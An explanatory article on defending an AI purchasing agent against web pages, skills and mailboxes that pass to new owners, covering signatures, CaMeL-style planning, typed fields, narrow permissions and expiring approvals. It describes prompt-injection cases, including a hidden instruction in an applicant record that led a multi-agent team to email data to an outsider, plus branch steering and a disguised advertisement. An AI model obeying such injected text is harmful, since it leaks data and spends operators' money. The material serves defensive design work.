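NVIDIA adopted the OpenSSF Model Signing format for agent skills in 2026. The format builds on Sigstore, a system for signing software. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a separate signature file that covers a skill's whole folder, including its instructions, scripts and reference material. Users check the signature with a root certificate that NVIDIA publishes. The company points out that many registries can identify who uploaded a skill, but far fewer let developers verify the files after downloading them.

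This would help if somebody altered a skill on its way from NVIDIA to the user, or if a stranger put a different one at the same address. It does not cover pages that a skill fetches later, such as Moltbook's heartbeat file.

Red Hat's *Who really built that?* uses Sigstore to sign agent cards, files that describe an agent to other systems. Someone who swapped a card could redirect the agent's traffic or add malicious tool definitions, and the usual identity check on the running program would still succeed. Red Hat chose Sigstore partly because private keys that last for years are targets for theft. Sigstore can instead issue a short-lived certificate tied to the signer's account, so the signer has no permanent key to guard. However, the signature is only as trustworthy as the account, which may itself change hands.

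### Stolen, sold and lost keys

When a company is sold, its signing key can be sold with it. The new owner's signatures are then valid, so the agent has no reason to reject them. Checking signatures protects against the buyer of a domain only if the buyer doesn't also get the key. If websites had accepted only Polyfill code signed with a key held solely by its creator, Andrew Betts, Funnull could not have used the domain it bought to send them its own code.

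Signatures made with a stolen key also look genuine, and skills can be used to steal keys. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign that ran throughout July 2026, reached more than 1.7 million installations, and collected login keys, cloud credentials and package-manager tokens from developers' computers and automated build systems. A signing key on the same computer would be at similar risk. Toolmark, a signing tool described in devashi-sh.pages.dev's *Ed25519 signing for AI agent skills*, keeps the private key in a file in the author's home folder.

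A thief who has the supplier's key still needs a way to deliver the signed text, such as control of the supplier's website. If the supplier keeps the key on the web server, a single break-in can give the thief both. If the key is on another computer, an intruder on the web server can change the page but can't make the agent accept it.

Suppose instead that the supplier's only key was on a laptop that has broken. The next price list arrives with a new key and a note explaining the loss. A stranger who had taken over the domain could publish the same note, and the agent couldn't tell which of them had written it. The agent should therefore reject the list, and someone at the furniture maker should phone the supplier on a number from an old invoice, not one from the page.

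TUF avoids this problem when the publisher still has enough of its old keys. A new root list needs signatures from both the old keys and the new ones. If the old list requires two signatures and the new one requires three, the new list must carry at least two from the old keys and three from the new. An agent that has been switched off for a year can download every list it missed and check each against the one before it.

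With three root keys and a threshold of two, the supplier can lose one key and still appoint replacements, while a thief has to steal two. Raising the threshold to three would force a thief to steal all three, but losing a single key would then lock the supplier out. If a thief gets enough root keys to meet the threshold, TUF's specification describes a safe recovery as "nearly impossible", and the supplier has to send out new keys by some other route.

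### First contact and harmful text from the real publisher

An agent that finds a page through a web search has no saved key or hash to compare it with. If the agent accepts whatever key the page offers, it can detect a different key on later visits, but the first key it saved may have been a stranger's. TUF doesn't solve this either, because it requires the software to come with trusted root keys, so the user has to get the software from an honest source.

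In AIR's experiment with the imitation Stitch site, an agent that saved a key on its first visit would have saved AIR's key, so the later malicious page would have passed the check.

The right publisher can also sign harmful text. "Signing proves authorship, not safety" (devashi-sh.pages.dev), so Toolmark also has a language model look for suspicious patterns before publication. A trade publisher might sign an entire feed that includes an advertiser's text, and the valid signature would also cover any instruction hidden in the advertisement. The steel supplier could sign a price with the decimal point in the wrong place.

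Trusting a signature is therefore a broader approval than pinning a document. A pin lets the agent follow the text the manager read, while a saved key lets it accept everything the publisher signs until somebody removes the key. Li and colleagues criticise a similar arrangement in skills, which keep their authority after a user approves them once. The furniture maker should pin text that directs the agent, and use signatures for information that changes too often for a person to review.

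### What the furniture maker can pin or get signed

| Source | Can the operator pin it? | Could a signature protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared instruction document | Yes | Yes, if the purchasing manager signs each approved version |
| Supplier's page | No, because prices change | Yes, if the supplier signs dated price lists |
| News feed | Only items the agent has already read | Yes, if the publisher signs each item |
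| Mailbox | No | Only for messages from senders whose keys the operator has saved |

The instruction document is the only source the furniture maker can protect completely on its own. Pinning it is simpler than signing it because the same company reviews the text and runs the agent.

The supplier and the trade publisher would have to sign the next two themselves. If neither agrees, the agent has to read their pages without this protection, and a small customer may have little influence over either. A publisher that signed its items before sending them to a feed host would protect subscribers even if it later lost the host account. Chicago Public Media's subscribers could have rejected the podcast about strip clubs if the station had signed its episodes and their apps had checked the signatures.

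The mailbox has to accept messages from people the company has never dealt with, so most of its mail will be neither pinned nor signed with a known key. The standard checks on incoming mail can't replace these protections, because a new domain owner's messages pass them. The furniture maker could still ask its steel supplier to sign invoices with a key exchanged in advance. A stranger who took over the supplier's domain could then answer the agent's orders but could not produce an invoice that passed the signature check.

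## Limiting what a changed source can cause, and when to stop

If the steel supplier won't sign its prices, the purchasing agent has to read a page that may have passed to a stranger without any ownership check detecting it. The operator can still limit the damage by deciding beforehand which actions the page's text can trigger. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models, so their designs take away some of the agent's freedom, little of which is needed to buy steel tube.

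### Turning a page into a few values

The purchasing agent needs only a few facts from the supplier's page. A separate reading model, with no tools, could open the page and fill in a form: the price as a number, stock as yes or no, delivery time in whole days, and the product from the furniture maker's own list. Ordinary software would reject any other answer. The model that places orders would see only the form, which has no field that could hold an instruction such as one to email somebody the order history.

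Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, tested this idea on three agents.

| Agent | Tasks completed, normal design | Tasks completed, fixed fields | Successful attacks, normal design | Successful attacks, fixed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
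| Software bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The bug-fixing agent completed a third fewer tasks because the problem in a bug report is described in prose, much of which doesn't fit into fields. The purchasing agent should see only a small drop, since a price fits into a field.

However, the shopping agent used fixed fields only for customers' reviews and read the rest of each product page directly. That protects it from a hostile reviewer but not from a hostile shop. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) similarly assume that the site's owner is honest. They hide comments, advertisements and other outside material from the agent, which can ask a reading model about it. They suggest using the method with a list of trusted domains. A supplier's domain would stay on that list after a stranger bought it, so the furniture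 maker has to put the whole page through the form.

The method made tasks cost up to 1.84 times as much in Nikolić and colleagues' tests. Some tasks on the programming site GitLab needed free text, and the agent could complete them only if a user approved the text first, but an unattended agent can't rely on getting that approval.

The form also needs an answer for when the reader is unsure. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent that sorts bug reports and receives only "yes", "no" or "unclear" from its reader. A failure, a timeout or any other reply counts as "unclear". The furniture maker could add the same option and order nothing when the price is unclear.

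The form accepts a false price as easily as a true one, and Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent misinformation. Software could reject any price more than 20 percent below one that a person approved. If it compared each price with the last accepted one instead, a stranger could cut the price by 19 percent at a time and more than halve it in four cuts.

### Planning before reading

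Fixed fields limit what the agent learns from a page. The operator can also settle what the agent will do before it reads anything. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models, one that plans and holds the tools but never sees untrusted text, and one that reads the text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns this into a working system. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it operates:

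1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program for the task.
2. The program runs. When it needs something from a web page or an email, it asks the reading model and stores the answer without showing it to the planner.
3. The software running the program records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it can apply rules, such as a ban on emailing private data to outsiders.

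For the purchasing agent, the program might fetch the page, get the price from it, order 200 tubes if the price is below the threshold, and otherwise stop. A hostile page can't add an email or a second order, because the program contains neither, but it can still trigger the order by showing a low price. Researchers call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among branches that the planner wrote.

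The new owner could also learn the furniture maker's price threshold by lowering the price a little each day until the agent placed an order. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a more general version of this leak, in which a program sends a 1 or a 0 depending on the reading model's answer. Labels that track private data from one value to the next can miss this leak, because neither digit is private in itself.

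Data can leak more directly if the reading model drafts replies. If the model sees both a supplier's email and the order history, a hostile email could get it to quote the history in its reply, which the program would then send. Marking the history as private and blocking any reply based on it would stop this.

CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes, and the size of the reduction varies greatly with the kind of work. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each agent in a team its own CaMeL and ran five models on 112 industrial tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate test, it cut the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent, with nearly all of the improvement coming from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, although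 the researchers warn that stronger attacks might have succeeded.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a greater loss of usefulness. In its test, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw's own system completed 59. The test used an adapted version of CaMeL, and SecureClaw's developers had an interest in their own system doing better.

Planning ahead is hardest for an agent that clicks through a screen, because the planner has to anticipate what might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had their planner write programs that averaged 213 lines, and about half the steps were fallbacks that never ran. The strongest models kept at most 57 percent of their normal performance. The researchers also steered the agent to websites of their choice by disguising an advertisement as a cookie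 notice.

The purchasing agent would probably lose less than these results suggest. Each benchmark task is new, but this agent does the same job 2,190 times a year. The purchasing manager could have a programmer write and test the plan once, and the agent would then need no planning model. If the supplier offers a tool for calling the shop, the agent should also use that instead of operating the shop's screen.

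Splitting the work among several agents can undo the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One applicant record contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the data to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, which cut attack success to zero but lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 points on average. An agent that writes free-text notes for its own next run could have the same weakness if the planner reads those notes as instructions.

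The planner also trusts its first request completely, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies as a gap. If the purchasing agent's planner takes that request from the shared instruction document, a stranger who edits the document controls the plan. Separating the models doesn't prevent this, so the furniture maker still has to pin the document.

### Narrower permissions

A written instruction to the model is a weak limit, because the model can disregard it. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues examined OpenClaw and three similar agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in one context, and ran their file access controls with the same privileges as the component that processed incoming text. An operating system separates access controls from the programs they restrict, so that a program can't rewrite them. The furniture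 maker can get the same separation by having its bank, mail server and payment software enforce the limits.

| What the agent may do now | Narrower permission | What a hostile source could still cause |
|---|---|---|
| Spend up to €5,000 per order | A card that pays only the supplier's merchant account, up to €5,000 a month | A real order that nobody wanted |
| Email anyone | Email only addresses that a person has listed | A misleading message to a listed address, which may itself have changed hands |
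| Pay an invoice that matches an order | One payment per order, to a bank account that a person has recorded | Payment of a genuine debt too early |
| Write free-text notes | Save only dated values and their source | A false price in the records |

The restricted card matters because the supplier's shop may share a domain with its price page. If a stranger buys that domain, the agent could give them the shop password and card number the next time it tries to order. The bank would refuse a charge from any other merchant, and the password should not open any other account.

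Permissions can also shrink during a run. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses a "fence", which withdraws dangerous tools the first time an agent reads untrusted text and returns them only in a new session. In its banking example, a bill contains an instruction to also pay an attacker. The fence stops payments to accounts that aren't on an approved list, but an injection could still make the agent pay an approved company twice. The rule of one payment per order prevents the second payment.

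### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of these three properties in any session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check.

The purchasing agent has all three. It reads a web page and a public mailbox, has a card and an order history, and places orders and sends email. Meta's closest example is a travel assistant that searches the web and has access to its user's private details. In that example, a person must confirm every reservation or deposit.

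The furniture maker could instead remove the untrustworthy input by reading only sources that nobody else can change. For this purpose, the operator should count every other source as untrustworthy, even one it trusts now, because that source can change hands.

It could also split each run into two sessions. The first session reads the sources and saves the completed form, without access to the card or the order history. The second can place orders but reads only the form. If the first session could also pass on a paragraph of explanation, untrustworthy text would reach the second.

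Requiring a person to approve every order is less safe than it sounds. Willison recounts an August 2026 Anthropic study in which each of 1,053 paid testers received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6 percent refused. Anthropic calculated that its automatic checker for coding agents would have blocked 89 percent of those commands. The company published the study to promote the checker, and approving commands during a long coding session differs from approving a purchase. Still, the result supports Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' warning about tired approvers. The purchasing manager is more likely to read each request if two arrive a month rather than six a day. Each request should show the new price beside the last approved one.

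Meta admits that its rule is awkward for background processes, where asking a person may be disruptive or ineffective. Meta also doesn't claim that the rule prevents misinformation, so a false bargain could still persuade the manager.

### Approvals that expire

The operator can give a source's approval an end date. The agent's software then stops using the source on that date unless a fresh check succeeds. An approval with no end date would stay in force even if the checking program broke or its owner left the company.

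The interval between checks determines how long a new owner can go unnoticed. The purchasing agent reads the supplier's page six times a day, so if the page changes hands just after a weekly check, the agent can read it 42 times before the next one. The table assumes that the check can detect the change. Its last column shows the worst case, in which the agent spends its full €5,000 on every run.

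| When the software checks ownership | Most reads after the change | Average, if the change can come at any time | Most the agent could spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 42 | About 21 | €210,000 |
| Every day | 6 | About 3 | €30,000 |
| Before each read | 0 | 0 | €0 |
| Before each order | No limit | No limit | €0 |

A check before each order can only prevent the order, not reduce how often the agent reads the page. The agent could read the stranger's page for months while the price stayed above the threshold, and each visit would be another chance for an injection. Emails, payments and saved notes need the same check, since any of them could do harm without an order.

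A monthly spending limit of €5,000 would cut the first two figures in the last column to €5,000 for any week that falls within a single month. If the operator can make only one improvement, the spending limit is probably the better choice, because it works even when the ownership check can't detect the change.

Even a weekly check would usually give warning of an ordinary .com expiry, because the page is offline for at least 43 days before a stranger could register the name, which allows about six checks. Frequent checks matter more for auctions and for country domains with short recovery periods, though they help only if the registry supplies the information they need.

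Checking before every read takes little effort, but lookups sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to a change of owner. The software could let an approval last for 24 hours after the latest successful check. A single failed lookup would then not interrupt the agent, but a lookup that showed a new owner would end the approval at once. The agent would read a new owner's content at most six times, and only if the lookups failed all day.

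Checking more often doesn't help if the check can't detect an unannounced sale. In that case, a person has to renew the approval, for example by phoning the supplier. A call every six months would leave up to 1,095 reads between renewals, and a monthly call would leave about 180.

### Stop, continue or ask

When a check fails, the operator can have the agent stop, continue with the last good copy, or ask a person. The right choice depends on how likely the alarm is to be correct and how much harm each possible mistake would do.

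Suppose that stopping purchases for a day costs the furniture maker €100 in delays, and that a fraudulent order costs €5,000. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a real change of owner is above 2 percent, since 2 percent of €5,000 is €100. In the earlier example, a new certificate was a true alarm only once in 400 times, so the expected loss from ignoring one is €12.50, well below the €100 cost of stopping. A creation date later than the trust date is nearly always a true alarm, so the agent should stop immediately when it finds one.

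The calculation changes with the agent's permissions. If the most it could lose were €500, stopping it would be worthwhile only when the chance of that loss was above 20 percent. An operator who limits what the agent can spend can therefore let it keep working through more doubtful alarms.

The four sources also call for different responses.

| Source | If an ownership check fails | If the source disappears |
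|---|---|---|
| Supplier's page | Stop ordering and phone the supplier | Stop ordering, and require a new approval if the page returns after two days or more |
| News feed | Continue without it | Continue without it |
| Shared instruction document | Use the approved copy for a few days and ask the purchasing manager | The same |
| Mailbox | Hold payments and replies to the sender concerned | Ask whoever runs the mail server |

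An agent can work from the approved copy of the instruction document for a few days before the copy risks being out of date, but an old copy of the price page is no use even for a day, because the shop will charge today's price.

The two-day rule for the supplier's page keeps the agent from automatically resuming purchases when prices reappear after an outage. After twelve failed reads in a row, the agent would ask a person what to do.

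Stopping should never require permission from the system that checks the agent's other actions. Willison describes a test in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run malware. In a few runs, Claude detected the malware and tried to end its process, but Anthropic's automatic checker blocked the command. The furniture maker needs an off switch outside the agent, such as a bank setting that freezes the card.

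### When nobody answers

The purchasing manager may be on holiday when the check fails. Suppose the agent has stopped ordering and sent a question, and a notice then appears on the supplier's page. It announces a new owner and says the furniture maker has already agreed to continue.

The notice might be true, since the supplier may have sold the business and the manager may have taken the call before leaving. But a stranger could have written it, just like the note about a lost signing key, and Anthropic's audit of Fable 5.1 suggests that a model can't reliably tell whether such claims are true.

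A source under suspicion should have no part in ending its own suspension. The simplest way to ensure this is to keep its text from the model until a person restores the source, so that the agent never has to judge any claim that the source is safe again. That person should give permission through a channel the operator set up beforehand, such as a login to the agent's control panel. Email is unsuitable because anyone can write to the agent's mailbox.

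This rule will sometimes keep an honest supplier waiting. The furniture maker can limit the disruption by naming a deputy who can restore a source, and by approving a second supplier for small orders in an emergency. The agent could buy €500 of tube elsewhere while the manager is away, if that supplier passes its own check.

If neither the manager nor the deputy replies, the agent shouldn't wait forever with a working card. The manager may have left the company, and nobody else may know that the agent exists. At set-up, the operator can give the card, the shop login and the schedule an end date, so that they expire even if nobody remembers them.

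### Retiring a name

Old software with no end date can keep requesting files from addresses that their owners have abandoned. watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later* (2025) describes the security company's search for abandoned storage "buckets" on Amazon's S3 service. A bucket is a named space for files, with its own web address. If its owner deletes it, another customer can create a bucket with the same name and answer requests meant for the old one.

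From November 2024, watchTowr searched for references to missing buckets that governments, large companies and popular software projects seemed to have used. It registered about 150 of them for a little over $400, including the logs. In two months, the buckets received more than eight million requests for software updates, programs, server settings and other files. Some came from government and military networks, banks and universities. watchTowr recorded the requests but didn't send anything malicious in return.

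Many of the requests came from software that nobody had set to stop sending them. Almost 3,000 network addresses contacted the bucket of Houseparty, a social app that closed in 2021. Another bucket once held releases of the programming tool Emscripten. Emscripten's developers removed the bucket's address from their documentation in March 2015, but requests were still arriving nine years later.

Not all of the eight million requests could have led to a break-in, because some of the programs would have checked a signature and rejected a stranger's file. In most cases watchTowr couldn't tell who was behind a network address, and it didn't count AI agents. But an agent with a saved address and a schedule could keep sending requests in the same way.

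watchTowr then had to dispose of the buckets. Releasing them would have let anyone who read the study take them over, and keeping them forever wasn't practical. It returned a few to companies whose security teams it already knew. For the others, it couldn't be sure of finding the right person in a large organisation, and feared handing a bucket to someone dishonest. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, took over nearly all of them and withdrew the names from circulation, so that nobody can register them again.

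AWS has since made the problem avoidable for new buckets. AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets* (2026) announced bucket names reserved for one customer's account. The older shared names remain available, however, and AWS warns in its documentation that other customers can re-create a name after its owner deletes it. heise online's *AWS S3* describes the change as ending this kind of takeover only for new buckets, so a skill that refers to an old bucket is no safer than before.

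The owner of a source can prevent most of this by keeping its name registered after retiring it. The steel supplier could renew its old domain after a merger and replace the price page with a notice of closure. An agent's software could treat 410, the web's standard code for a permanently removed page, as a signal to stop and alert its operator. The notice lasts only as long as the registration, and Emscripten's experience suggests that even nine years may be too short.

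Bachu recommends removing DNS records that point to services a company no longer has. For a page on a rented cloud service, it is safer to remove the record before cancelling the service, so that the record never points to a service the company has given up.

Marketplaces can check the addresses inside the skills they list and delist a skill when one of its addresses goes dead, before someone else registers the name. They should also notify people who have already installed the skill, because delisting protects only new users. Similarly, removing an address from Emscripten's documentation did nothing for the computers that had already saved it.
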